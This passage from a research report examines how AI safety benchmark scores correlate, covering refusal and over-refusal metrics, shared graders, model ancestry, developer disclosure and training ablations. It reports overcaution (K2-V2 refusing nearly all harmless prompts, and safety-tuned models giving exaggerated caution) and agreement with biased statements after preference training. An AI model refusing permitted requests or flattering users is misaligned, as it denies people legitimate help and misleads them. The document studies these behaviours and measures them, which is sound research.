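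Combining several behaviours in one score can create apparent differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on overall HarmBench ability. On 13 items, one company's models still passed more often than the other's. When the researchers matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. This fits the idea that the companies' models differ in their mix of strengths, which a single score hides. But it doesn't rule out real differences between the companies on particular topics, because the matching used the same items being tested and could have hidden those differences.

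Weak correlations can also mislead. The average pass rates on three other sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety were between 92% and 94%. When almost every model passes almost every item, most of the remaining variation may be noise, and the test will correlate weakly even with another test of the same behaviour. A weak correlation is therefore evidence of two separate behaviours only if both tests distinguish between models.

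### Over-refusal as a check

A test made up only of harmful requests can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses everything. Ettinger and colleagues report an extreme case among the models they compared with Olmo 3 on WildJailbreak, a test with 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts in a similar style. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

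Two simple combinations separate strictness from good judgment. Let h be the percentage of harmful prompts that a model refuses and b the percentage of harmless prompts that it answers:

$$\text{strictness}=\frac{h+(100-b)}{2},\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{h+b}{2}$$

Strictness is the average of the two refusal rates. Balanced accuracy is the average rate of correct decisions, and it is 50 for any model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often.

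| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Strictness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 12.6 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 13.7 | 99.2 | 7.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 47.0 | 94.0 | 26.5 | 70.5 |
| K2-V2 70B | 99.6 | 5.7 | 97.0 | 52.7 |

K2-V2 is by far the safest of the four on harmful prompts alone, but its balanced accuracy (the average of h and b) is the lowest because it hardly distinguishes between harmful and harmless prompts. Ettinger and colleagues use balanced accuracy as a model's WildJailbreak score. This prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything, but it also gives two very different models, K2-V2 and Qwen 3 32B, similar scores, so an analyst needs both columns to tell them apart.

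The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in style. K2-V2 scored 87.9% on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that use alarming words or phrasing, so it must have answered at least about three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Testing only with XSTest would miss most of the over-refusal that appears when harmless prompts look like jailbreaks.

Adding an over-refusal test to an overall average doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the scores can largely cancel out. With HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between pairs is (0.89 - 0.67 - 0.77)/3, or about -0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises this average to 0.78 and makes the combined score much easier to estimate from a few items. But the combined score then measures strictness. It can show what the tests have in common,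 but it isn't useful for ranking models by safety, because a model can improve it by refusing harmless requests.

Refusal and over-refusal tests conflict only partly. Their average correlation across the larger collection in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* was -0.42, so some models could do well on both.

### Shared graders

For most tests with free-text answers, a classifier or another language model labels each answer as safe or unsafe. If two tests use the same grader, its mistakes can make their scores correlate.

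Ettinger and colleagues used one classifier, WildGuard, to grade six of their safety tests, including HarmBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. WildGuard's developers trained it to label harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals (*WildGuard*, 2024). On the project's own test set, it detected harmful prompts with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 91.7% for plain prompts and 85.5% for adversarial ones, so it makes mistakes. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an earlier family of Allen Institute models, also used WildGuard for its refusal tests. The report describes WildGuard and WildJailbreak as popular training datasets as well.

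A developer could therefore train a model on the same examples that trained the grader, or use the grader to filter the model's training data. The model might learn to phrase refusals in ways the grader recognises, which would raise its score on every test the grader marks. A model trained on other data might refuse just as often, but in words the grader sometimes misses. Because the grader's errors would differ between training recipes, the recipes would appear to affect several safety properties at once.

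Using the same grader for two tests affects the correlation between their scores only if the grader's errors vary between models. A grader that is equally lenient to all models raises every score by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. But suppose models' true scores on the two tests are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 4 points on each. The grader adds an error that is the same on both tests for any one model but varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, each measured score has a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, and the covariance between them is 9. The measured scores then have a correlation of 9/25, or 0.36, entirely because of the grader's errors.

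Language models used as judges can disagree a great deal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three of them to judge 141 answers that four models gave to AILuminate prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average rating. Disagreements over particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the instructions' wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The three sources together made up about 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out.

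The largest of these figures is the least worrying for correlations, because a single strict judge grading every model lowers all the scores together. The 16.7% is a greater concern, because disagreements over particular answers may affect some models more than others. Messing did not separately estimate how far each judge favours particular models, and four models would be too few to learn much about developers.

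*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares grading methods more broadly, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The researchers tried to predict how strongly two tests would correlate from whether they measured the same concept and whether both or neither used a language model as judge. The coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a grading method and -0.058 for sharing a concept. However, all but one of the refusal tests used such a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did. Grading method and concept therefore almost coincide, much as recipe and developer do when each developer has one recipe. Most of the pairs that could separate the two effects combine a reasoning test with a comprehension test, and those scores would correlate anyway because both depend on capability. The clearest evidence that grading method matters comes from the one multiple-choice refusal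 test, whose results resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

A second language model also regraded four of the tests. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal moved only from -0.42 to -0.48, so that result doesn't depend on the first judge. But the second judge also graded all four tests, so any errors it repeated across them would still affect the correlation.

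### Applying the checks to a table of scores

To group tests by behaviour, an analyst can work out how a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would score on each test. If the first would get full marks and the second none, the test measures refusal, whatever its name. The analyst can then check the grouping against results from real models, where tests in one group should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests in other groups. If item-level results are available, the analyst can also look for tests that mix behaviours, as HarmBench does, and split them. Averaging the scores within each group then avoids counting five refusal tests as five separate pieces of evidence that safety properties rise together.

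Each group of refusal tests needs an over-refusal test with similar prompts. The analyst can then compute strictness and balanced accuracy for every model and correlate both with the other safety score. If resistance to planted instructions rises with strictness but not with balanced accuracy, the resistant models may simply decline more of everything. Testing whether they still carry out legitimate instructions would help to check this explanation.

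The last step is to grade the answers again with a second grader, and preferably to compare the first grader's scores on one test with the second grader's scores on the other. Using the second grader on both tests would only replace one set of shared errors with another. In the example above, the correlation would fall from 0.36 to zero if the two graders' errors were unrelated. Another classifier trained on WildGuard's data would be a poor check on WildGuard because it might make the same mistakes.

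The two graders must also give credit for the same behaviour. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which tested the effects of training on WildJailbreak data, used GPT-4 to identify refusals and told it that a refusal could include safe alternative suggestions. Ettinger and colleagues gave credit for any harmless answer on the HarmBench test, but only for a refusal on the DoAnythingNow test. If the credited behaviour and the grader both change, either could cause a fall in the correlation.

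A second grader can show that two graders disagree, but not which one is right. As Messing points out, deciding that requires comparing their grades with known correct labels, such as those assigned by people. The sample should include answers from models by every developer in the table, so that the analyst can see whether a grader's mistakes favour some developers' models.

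## Recording what models and developers share

Tables of safety scores usually list each model's developer, but a name such as OpenAI or Alibaba covers many practices, and different developers may have trained their models on the same data. Before adjusting for the developer as a possible common cause of the scores, an analyst needs to record what went into each model and how customers access it.

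### What a developer's name stands for

Some safety measures change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others affect only the product that customers use, and others still determine whether the public gets the model.

| Practice | What it is | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | A document describing how the developer wants its models to act | The weights, if the training data follows it |
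| Refusal data | Harmful requests with refusals as the right answers | The weights |
| Preference training | Training on judgments of which answer is better | The weights |
| Red-teaming | Attacks on the model by testers before release | The weights or the filters, depending on how the developer responds |
| System prompt | Standing instructions added to every conversation | The served product |
| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | The served product |
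| Release thresholds | Levels of risk at which the developer delays or cancels a release | Which models reach the public |
| Release date | When the model came out | Nothing directly, but later developers have more methods and data to draw on |

A commercial model's score can reflect its provider's filters, as in *aiXamine*, and sometimes a second model as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one popular capability index scores two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, as deployed systems with fallbacks (backups that can take over from the main model). Each row in a table of scores should therefore include how the tester accessed the model. Analysts studying training recipes can run open weights directly but can rarely do this with closed models, so comparing open and closed models partly means comparing weights alone with filtered products.

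### The safety training of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's training data. Ettinger and colleagues took the model's safety prompts from three public sets. CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, and many prompts in both are written as jailbreaks.

| Training set | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Share of all prompts |
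|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, instruction tuning | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 4.0% |
| Think, DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, instruction tuning | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 10.3% |

The institute had already used these safety prompts for its Tülu 3 models. For the Think branch, it generated new answers to them with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Instruct branch started from the instruction-tuned Think model, so it had also learned from R1's answers before training on its own data.

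The final stage, reinforcement learning, used about 100,000 prompts for the Think models. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's average safety score still rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the institute extended this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak test prompts, up from 25.6%, and answered 92.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99.7%. An analyst who recorded only the safety datasets would record the same recipe for both versions.

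Developers' choice of tests also matters. The institute used six safety tests during development, including HarmBench and XSTest, and kept four others unseen, including WMDP. Two of the six come from the same projects as the WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak training data. The institute removed training examples that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. This removes near-copies, but a model can still learn a test's style from similar training prompts.

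### What closed developers disclose

Closed developers don't publish their training data in this way, but some describe their safety measures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main model and how they manage it.

Anthropic (for Claude 4) and OpenAI (for o3) both listed the safety measures they added in post-training, which change the model's weights. They matched these measures to particular risks and published evaluations of how well they worked. Both companies also described protections that act on the served system, including protections against attacks on their own products and ones they offered or recommended to outside developers who build on their models. Both reported risk evaluations when they released the models and named outside organisations they had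 hired to evaluate risks.

Neither developer disclosed the size or composition of its training data, and OpenAI didn't disclose which other models, if any, o3 derives from. We know that both developers take several kinds of safety measure, which could make unrelated safety scores rise together, but we don't know how much refusal data either used or whether any of it came from the same source.

### Training on other developers' models

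Developers also influence one another's models. For part of the Instruct preference data, the Allen Institute sampled four answers to each prompt from a pool that included models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Microsoft and 01.AI, and its own OLMo 2 models. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, and the institute trained Olmo to prefer the best answer to the worst. The institute took exactly two of the four answers from smaller or older models, because earlier attempts had produced answers too similar in quality to be useful.

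For other pairs, including all the Think preference data, the institute used no judge and treated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. On harmful prompts, it therefore preferred the larger model's answer whether or not that answer was a refusal.

Olmo might have become more lenient as a result, because Qwen3 32B refuses few jailbreaks, but the evidence is mixed. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 80.9% to 72.5%, but raised the Think model's rate from 23.4% to 27.5%.

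Models can also share training data through public datasets. The institute built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. They have different base models from Olmo 3 but were trained on many of the same safety prompts. Anyone can download WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, so a developer that doesn't disclose its training data may have used them too.

The developer's name is sometimes the wrong label for a model's ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. Recording it only as a DeepSeek model would omit its relation to the Qwen models in the same table.

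### Do related models make the same mistakes?

If shared ancestry matters, related models should make similar errors as well as get similar scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Overall agreement would have been less informative, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

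| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is weak evidence of shared training, because even unrelated models would tend to pick the more plausible wrong answers. It's more useful to compare pairs of models that share a developer or base architecture with pairs that don't. In a regression that controlled for the models' accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and by 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but HELM didn't have consistent information about architecture.

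Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Errors were again slightly more correlated between models from the same company, by 0.021, but the standard error was 0.012, so this could easily be chance.

On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer for agreement between two models. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 13.5 points higher than for two average models. Models from different companies may therefore become more alike as they improve, and recording only companies and architectures would miss this.

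A record of what models and developers share would also miss relationships that nobody has disclosed. On about 22% of the HELM questions, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

These results come from knowledge questions and CV ratings, so the figures may differ for safety tests. Each model also appears in many of the pairs used in the regressions (348 on the Hugging Face leaderboard), so the pairs are not independent. But the results do show that a shared developer and a shared architecture each help predict how similar two models' responses are. This also matters when choosing a grader. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially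 those from the same company or family.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

An analyst can look for undisclosed relatives by comparing what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, and related populations tend to have them in similar proportions. In PhyloLM, the start of a text plays the part of the gene, and the possible next tokens are its alleles. The similarity of two models is

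$$S(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2\right)}}$$

Here g is a text to continue, a is a possible continuation, and P(a | g) is how often a model produces a when given g. The similarity S is 1 if two models produce each continuation as often as each other, and 0 if they never produce the same one. The distance between them is -log S.

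Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. Model 1 chooses the first 80% of the time, model 2 chooses it 60% of the time and model 3 only 10%. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}{\sqrt{(0.8^2+0.2^2)(0.6^2+0.4^2)}}\approx0.94$$

The same calculation gives 0.35 for models 1 and 3, so model 1 looks much more closely related to model 2.

Yax and colleagues prompted models with lines from collections of mathematics and code, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. A prompt such as "May the force be with" would make all the models look related, because nearly every model would continue it in the same way. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers compared the first four characters of each continuation. One model might produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den", but both count as "Bide".

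They found that 128 texts with 32 samples of each gave a good balance between precision and the number of queries. With too few samples, even related models look different because they rarely produce the same continuation. The full procedure takes 4,096 short queries per model and uses about a tenth as many tokens as MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. It needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

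The method correctly recovered the branching of the family tree for five Mistral models whose history was public. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it generally grouped known families together, though Yax and colleagues say the distances are slightly biased for closed models.

A small distance suggests that two models are related but doesn't show how. The distance is the same in both directions, so identifying the parent requires other information, such as release dates. Models could also write similar text because they were trained on similar documents. And a family tree gives each model a single line of descent, so it can't accurately represent a model like Olmo 3, which was trained on the answers of many others.

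An analyst should also keep harmful requests out of the texts used to measure similarity between models. Otherwise two strict models could look related just because both refuse, and adjusting for their similarity would remove part of the pattern the analyst wants to explain.

### A coding sheet for models

The ten fields below cover most of what models and developers might share. The last column gives their values for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct.

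| Field | What to record | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Version and release date | The exact version tested and when it came out | Final version, November 2025 |
| Access and served protections | Weights or online service, with any filters, system prompt or fallback | Downloaded weights, no filter |
| Base model and size | The pretrained model and its number of parameters | Olmo 3 Base, 7 billion |
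| Parent model | Any later version from which training continued | Olmo 3 Think after instruction tuning |
| Teacher models | Models whose answers appear in the training data | GPT-4.1, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and others |
| Judges | Models that rated answers for training | GPT-4.1 for some preference pairs |
| Safety datasets | Names, number of examples, and whether they include harmless look-alikes | CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, with look-alikes |
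| Training stages | Every stage in order, including those inherited from the parent | Two rounds of instruction tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Tests used in development | Safety tests the developer consulted while making the model | HarmBench, XSTest and four others |
| Release decision | Risk thresholds, and how the developer chose the final version | Chosen by average score, answer length and informal tests |

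Each entry needs a source, a date and a note of whether the developer disclosed the information or the analyst inferred it. An entry should be "none" only if there is evidence that the developer didn't use the practice. If a developer has said nothing about its filters, the entry should be "undisclosed".

It also helps to fill in the sheet separately for each version, even when the developer is the same, because otherwise the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Think model would look identical. The analyst can then count the teachers or datasets each pair of models shares, and use that number to help decide how far to treat related models as separate evidence.

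### Handling missing information

Many entries will be missing. Wan and colleagues looked for several of the same facts, using the companies' main models as of May 2025.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Safety measures added in post-training | 8 |
| Which models it derives from | 7 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Training stages and objectives | About half |
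| Which risk each safety measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the safety measures work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

The gaps in disclosure follow a pattern. All five companies with open-weight models disclosed which models theirs derived from, but two of them, Alibaba and Meta, did not list their post-training safety measures. Amazon, Google and OpenAI listed their safety measures but did not disclose which models theirs derived from. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

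The simplest way to handle missing entries is to drop every model that has one, but this could remove most developers from the panel. If an analyst required entries for a model's ancestry, its post-training safety measures and its developer's risk thresholds, at most four of the 13 companies would remain (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and Writer). The excluded companies would include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

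Treating "undisclosed" as its own category keeps every model in the analysis, but it groups together developers that may have very different recipes. Statistical imputation, which predicts missing entries from similar models, usually assumes that, among models that look alike on the recorded fields, those with missing entries are no different from the rest. That assumption may not hold, because companies choose what to disclose. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about their data.

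A better approach is to try the possible answers and see whether the result changes. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether each developer trained on other companies' outputs, and six developers haven't said. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of yes and no answers, and the analyst can run the calculation for each one and report the lowest and highest results. If the correlation between two safety scores remains positive every time, the missing answers alone can't explain it away. This assumes that each developer followed the same practice for all its models, so a developer known to have changed its practice needs more than one entry.

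If there are too many gaps to try every combination, the analyst can start with the developers that contribute the most models and look harder for their missing entries. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind the index for all 13 companies. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which may fill some of the gaps.

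Analysts should save a copy of each disclosure when they find it, since companies sometimes stop publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The average score on the transparency index also fell from 58 to 41 between those years, but the index had changed most of its criteria and made several stricter, so the fall reflects more than a change in the companies' behaviour.

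## Testing one training ingredient on a fixed base model

An ablation is the most direct way to measure how a training ingredient, such as a shared dataset, affects safety scores. A researcher trains two models from the same base, with the same data and settings except for that ingredient, and runs both on several safety tests and some capability tests. The difference between their scores on test k estimates τ_k, the recipe effect on that test. Because the two models have the same base and the same developer, only the ingredient or chance can explain a difference. Running several tests matters because an ingredient with large effects on two of them will make their scores correlate in any panel where some models were trained with it and others weren't.

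### Refusal data

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran an ablation of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, using instruction tuning only. About 111,000 of their 939,000 training prompts came from three safety sets (CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix). They trained the model once with these sets and once without.

| Score | Full mix | Without safety sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
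| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 74.7 | -18.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 | -1.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 | -0.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.3 | 29.5 | +0.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.4 | -1.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.5 | -1.7 |
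| HumanEval+ (coding, stricter) | 81.4 | 79.6 | -1.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | -1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

The safety average fell by 18.4 points, while the average of the other eleven scores fell by about half a point. "Safety" is narrow here because all six tests measure refusal of harmful prompts, although two also include harmless ones. The score on TruthfulQA, the only test of another safety property, hardly changed. This agrees with the finding that refusal strictness and truthfulness are nearly independent across released models.

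Even without the safety sets, the model scored 74.7, about the same as Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (75.2). One possible reason is that ordinary chat data often contains refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested how much such refusals matter by training Llama 2 7B on a general instruction-tuning set, Tulu2Mix, with and without the examples that contained typical refusal phrases. Removing those examples raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 20.8% to 59.1%, and the share of toxic statements about social groups on ToxiGen from 3.3% to 65.9%. Chat quality was almost unchanged (5.87 and 5.84 out of 10 on MT-Bench).

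The researchers then added different parts of WildJailbreak to the version without refusals. The first four result columns in this table show the percentage of unsafe answers, so lower is safer. The last column shows the percentage of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the model refused.

| Added data | HarmBench | ToxiGen | DoAnythingNow | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
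| None | 59.1 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 4.5 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Both styles, harmful only | 5.7 | 1.8 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Both styles, harmful and harmless | 3.1 | 0.2 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Every addition improved all four safety scores, though by very different amounts. Adding direct prompts nearly eliminated harmful answers to the direct requests in HarmBench but gave much weaker protection against jailbreaks. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. As with K2-V2, XSTest hardly showed this problem. The same model refused only 10.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all the data.

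Safety data doesn't always have these effects. When the researchers instead added a mixture of older public safety data, harmful answers on HarmBench rose to 66.0%. The largest improvement was on DoAnythingNow, where the rate fell to 27.3%, but part of the mixture came from the same collection of jailbreaks as that test. The researchers suspect that much of the older data gave the model poor examples to imitate, because the "preferred" answers only had to be better than the alternatives.

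In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of refusal data. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA 7B on each mix. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make its answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

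Capability tests did not detect this. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and scores on two other tests were similarly flat. The WildJailbreak experiments used a hundred times as many safety examples and produced little over-refusal, but half of those examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers. The balance between harmful and harmless prompts therefore seems to matter more than the number of examples.

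### Why one dataset moves several scores

Training on refusals adjusts the weights so that the example refusals become more likely. The model uses the same weights to answer every other request, so the adjustment affects those answers too. For a small training step of size η on a dataset with loss L, the change in score k is approximately

$$\Delta s_k\approx-\eta\,\nabla s_k\cdot\nabla L$$

The gradient ∇L is the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Score k rises if that movement is partly in the direction that increases s_k fastest, and two scores rise together if this is true of both. The formula has no term for the effect of one score on the other, because the dataset changes each score directly.

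Refusals probably overlap a great deal in this sense, since many start with the same words. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Making "I'm sorry" more likely after a question about burglary could also make it more likely after a request for malware, and both changes would raise the model's score on a refusal test.

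After training on safety examples, a model is more likely to refuse a new prompt the more closely it resembles the training prompts. Bianchi and colleagues wrote their safety examples either as questions ("How do I break into a house?") or as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."). Models trained on the questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained on the instructions. Models also learn to refuse harmless prompts with alarming words, because these resemble harmful prompts, unless the training data includes helpful answers to similar prompts.

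Ablation results can also be used to estimate how much correlation an ingredient would create across models. If half the models in a panel have had the ingredient, it adds τ_xτ_y/4 to the covariance of two scores, because a yes-or-no variable split evenly has a variance of 1/4. The full WildJailbreak data reduced unsafe answers by 56.0 points on HarmBench and 65.7 points on ToxiGen. Suppose that half the models had this data and half had no refusals at all, and that everything else adds independent variation to each score with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation would be

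$$r=\frac{56.0\times65.7/4}{\sqrt{\left(56.0^2/4+20^2\right)\left(65.7^2/4+20^2\right)}}\approx0.70$$

The same calculation gives 0.01 for the effects of the Tülu 3 safety sets on the refusal average (18.4 points) and TruthfulQA (1.3 points). Refusal data alone could therefore explain a strong correlation between two tests on which refusing counts as safe, but not one between refusal and truthfulness. The 0.70 is probably too high for a real panel, where few chat models will have been trained without refusal data.

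### Preference training

Training on preference data pushes a model toward whatever the judges liked, which may help some safety properties and harm others. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama 7B on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, and another with DPO. They tested the models in five areas before and after training.

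| Area | Measure | Average change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise a wrong action | 31% better | Improved at both stages |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a text | No clear change | Small rise, then a fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with biased statements | 150% worse | Instruction tuning |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% worse | Instruction tuning |
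| Privacy | Revealing information given in confidence | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |

The percentage changes are relative to the starting values. Models initially failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrong actions, and this share fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Agreement with biased statements rose from under 40% to over 80%. Bias and truthfulness worsened mostly during instruction tuning, so the main cause was imitating the preferred answers, not the comparisons between answers.

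Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the rise in bias. The same tendency could explain the higher ethics score. All 983 ethics items described wrong actions, and the researchers asked the models whether each was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. In the bias test, saying yes meant agreeing with a stereotype. One change in behaviour could therefore raise one safety score and lower the other. Adding acceptable actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at moral judgment or just more agreeable.

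In Tülu 3, preference training had the opposite effect on truthfulness. Lambert and colleagues report these scores before and after the DPO stage:

| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| 8B | Safety average | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| 70B | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 |
| 70B | Safety average | 94.4 | 89.0 |

Much of this may be because GPT-4o, the judge, rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The 8B model's score on the DoAnythingNow jailbreaks fell from 88.3 to 69.7, while its score on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal, rose slightly from 90.4 to 92.4, so the model had apparently become less strict. In a panel that included models from before and after this stage, refusal and truthfulness would appear to trade off, though the recipe changed both.

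The two studies scored TruthfulQA differently, so their effect sizes aren't comparable, but the effects clearly go in opposite directions. More recent results are also mixed. In 2025, DPO made Olmo 3 Instruct refuse fewer jailbreaks and Olmo 3 Think refuse more. An analyst should therefore record whose preferences the data reflects and what the judges rated, since an analyst who knows only that DPO was used can infer little about its effect on safety scores.

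### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Training with a program that checks mathematics answers might not affect safety, because the program doesn't reward or penalize refusals of harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested this on six models trained with verifiable rewards for mathematics or coding and two trained by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. All came from versions of Qwen2.5. They compared each model with the one it was trained from on five sets of harmful prompts, using one grader that rates harm from 0 to 4 and another that labels answers harmful or not.

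They used a paired test for the ratings. If d_i is the change in harm on item i, and the n changes have mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d, then

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

Some prompts elicit harmful answers from almost any model. Pairing removes that variation and makes a small change easier to detect.

| Comparison with starting model | Average change | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
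|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards, harm rating | -0.019 | -0.040 to 0.006 | 0.971 |
| Verifiable rewards, harmful answers | -3.2 points | -4.1 to -2.3 points | 1.000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, harm rating | +0.828 | 0.784 to 0.871 | Below 0.001 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, harmful answers | +24.8 points | 22.7 to 26.7 points | Below 0.001 |

The tests could detect only an increase in harm, so the high p-values mean the researchers found no evidence of an increase. The p-values don't give the probability that the training was safe. The confidence intervals are more informative because they rule out all but a tiny average increase.

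However, the average combines models that changed in opposite directions. One starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 prompts in the largest set, BeaverTails. After training with verifiable rewards, one version did so for 52.6% and another for 38.0%. The 32-billion-parameter chat model, which was much safer to begin with, got worse on the same prompts:

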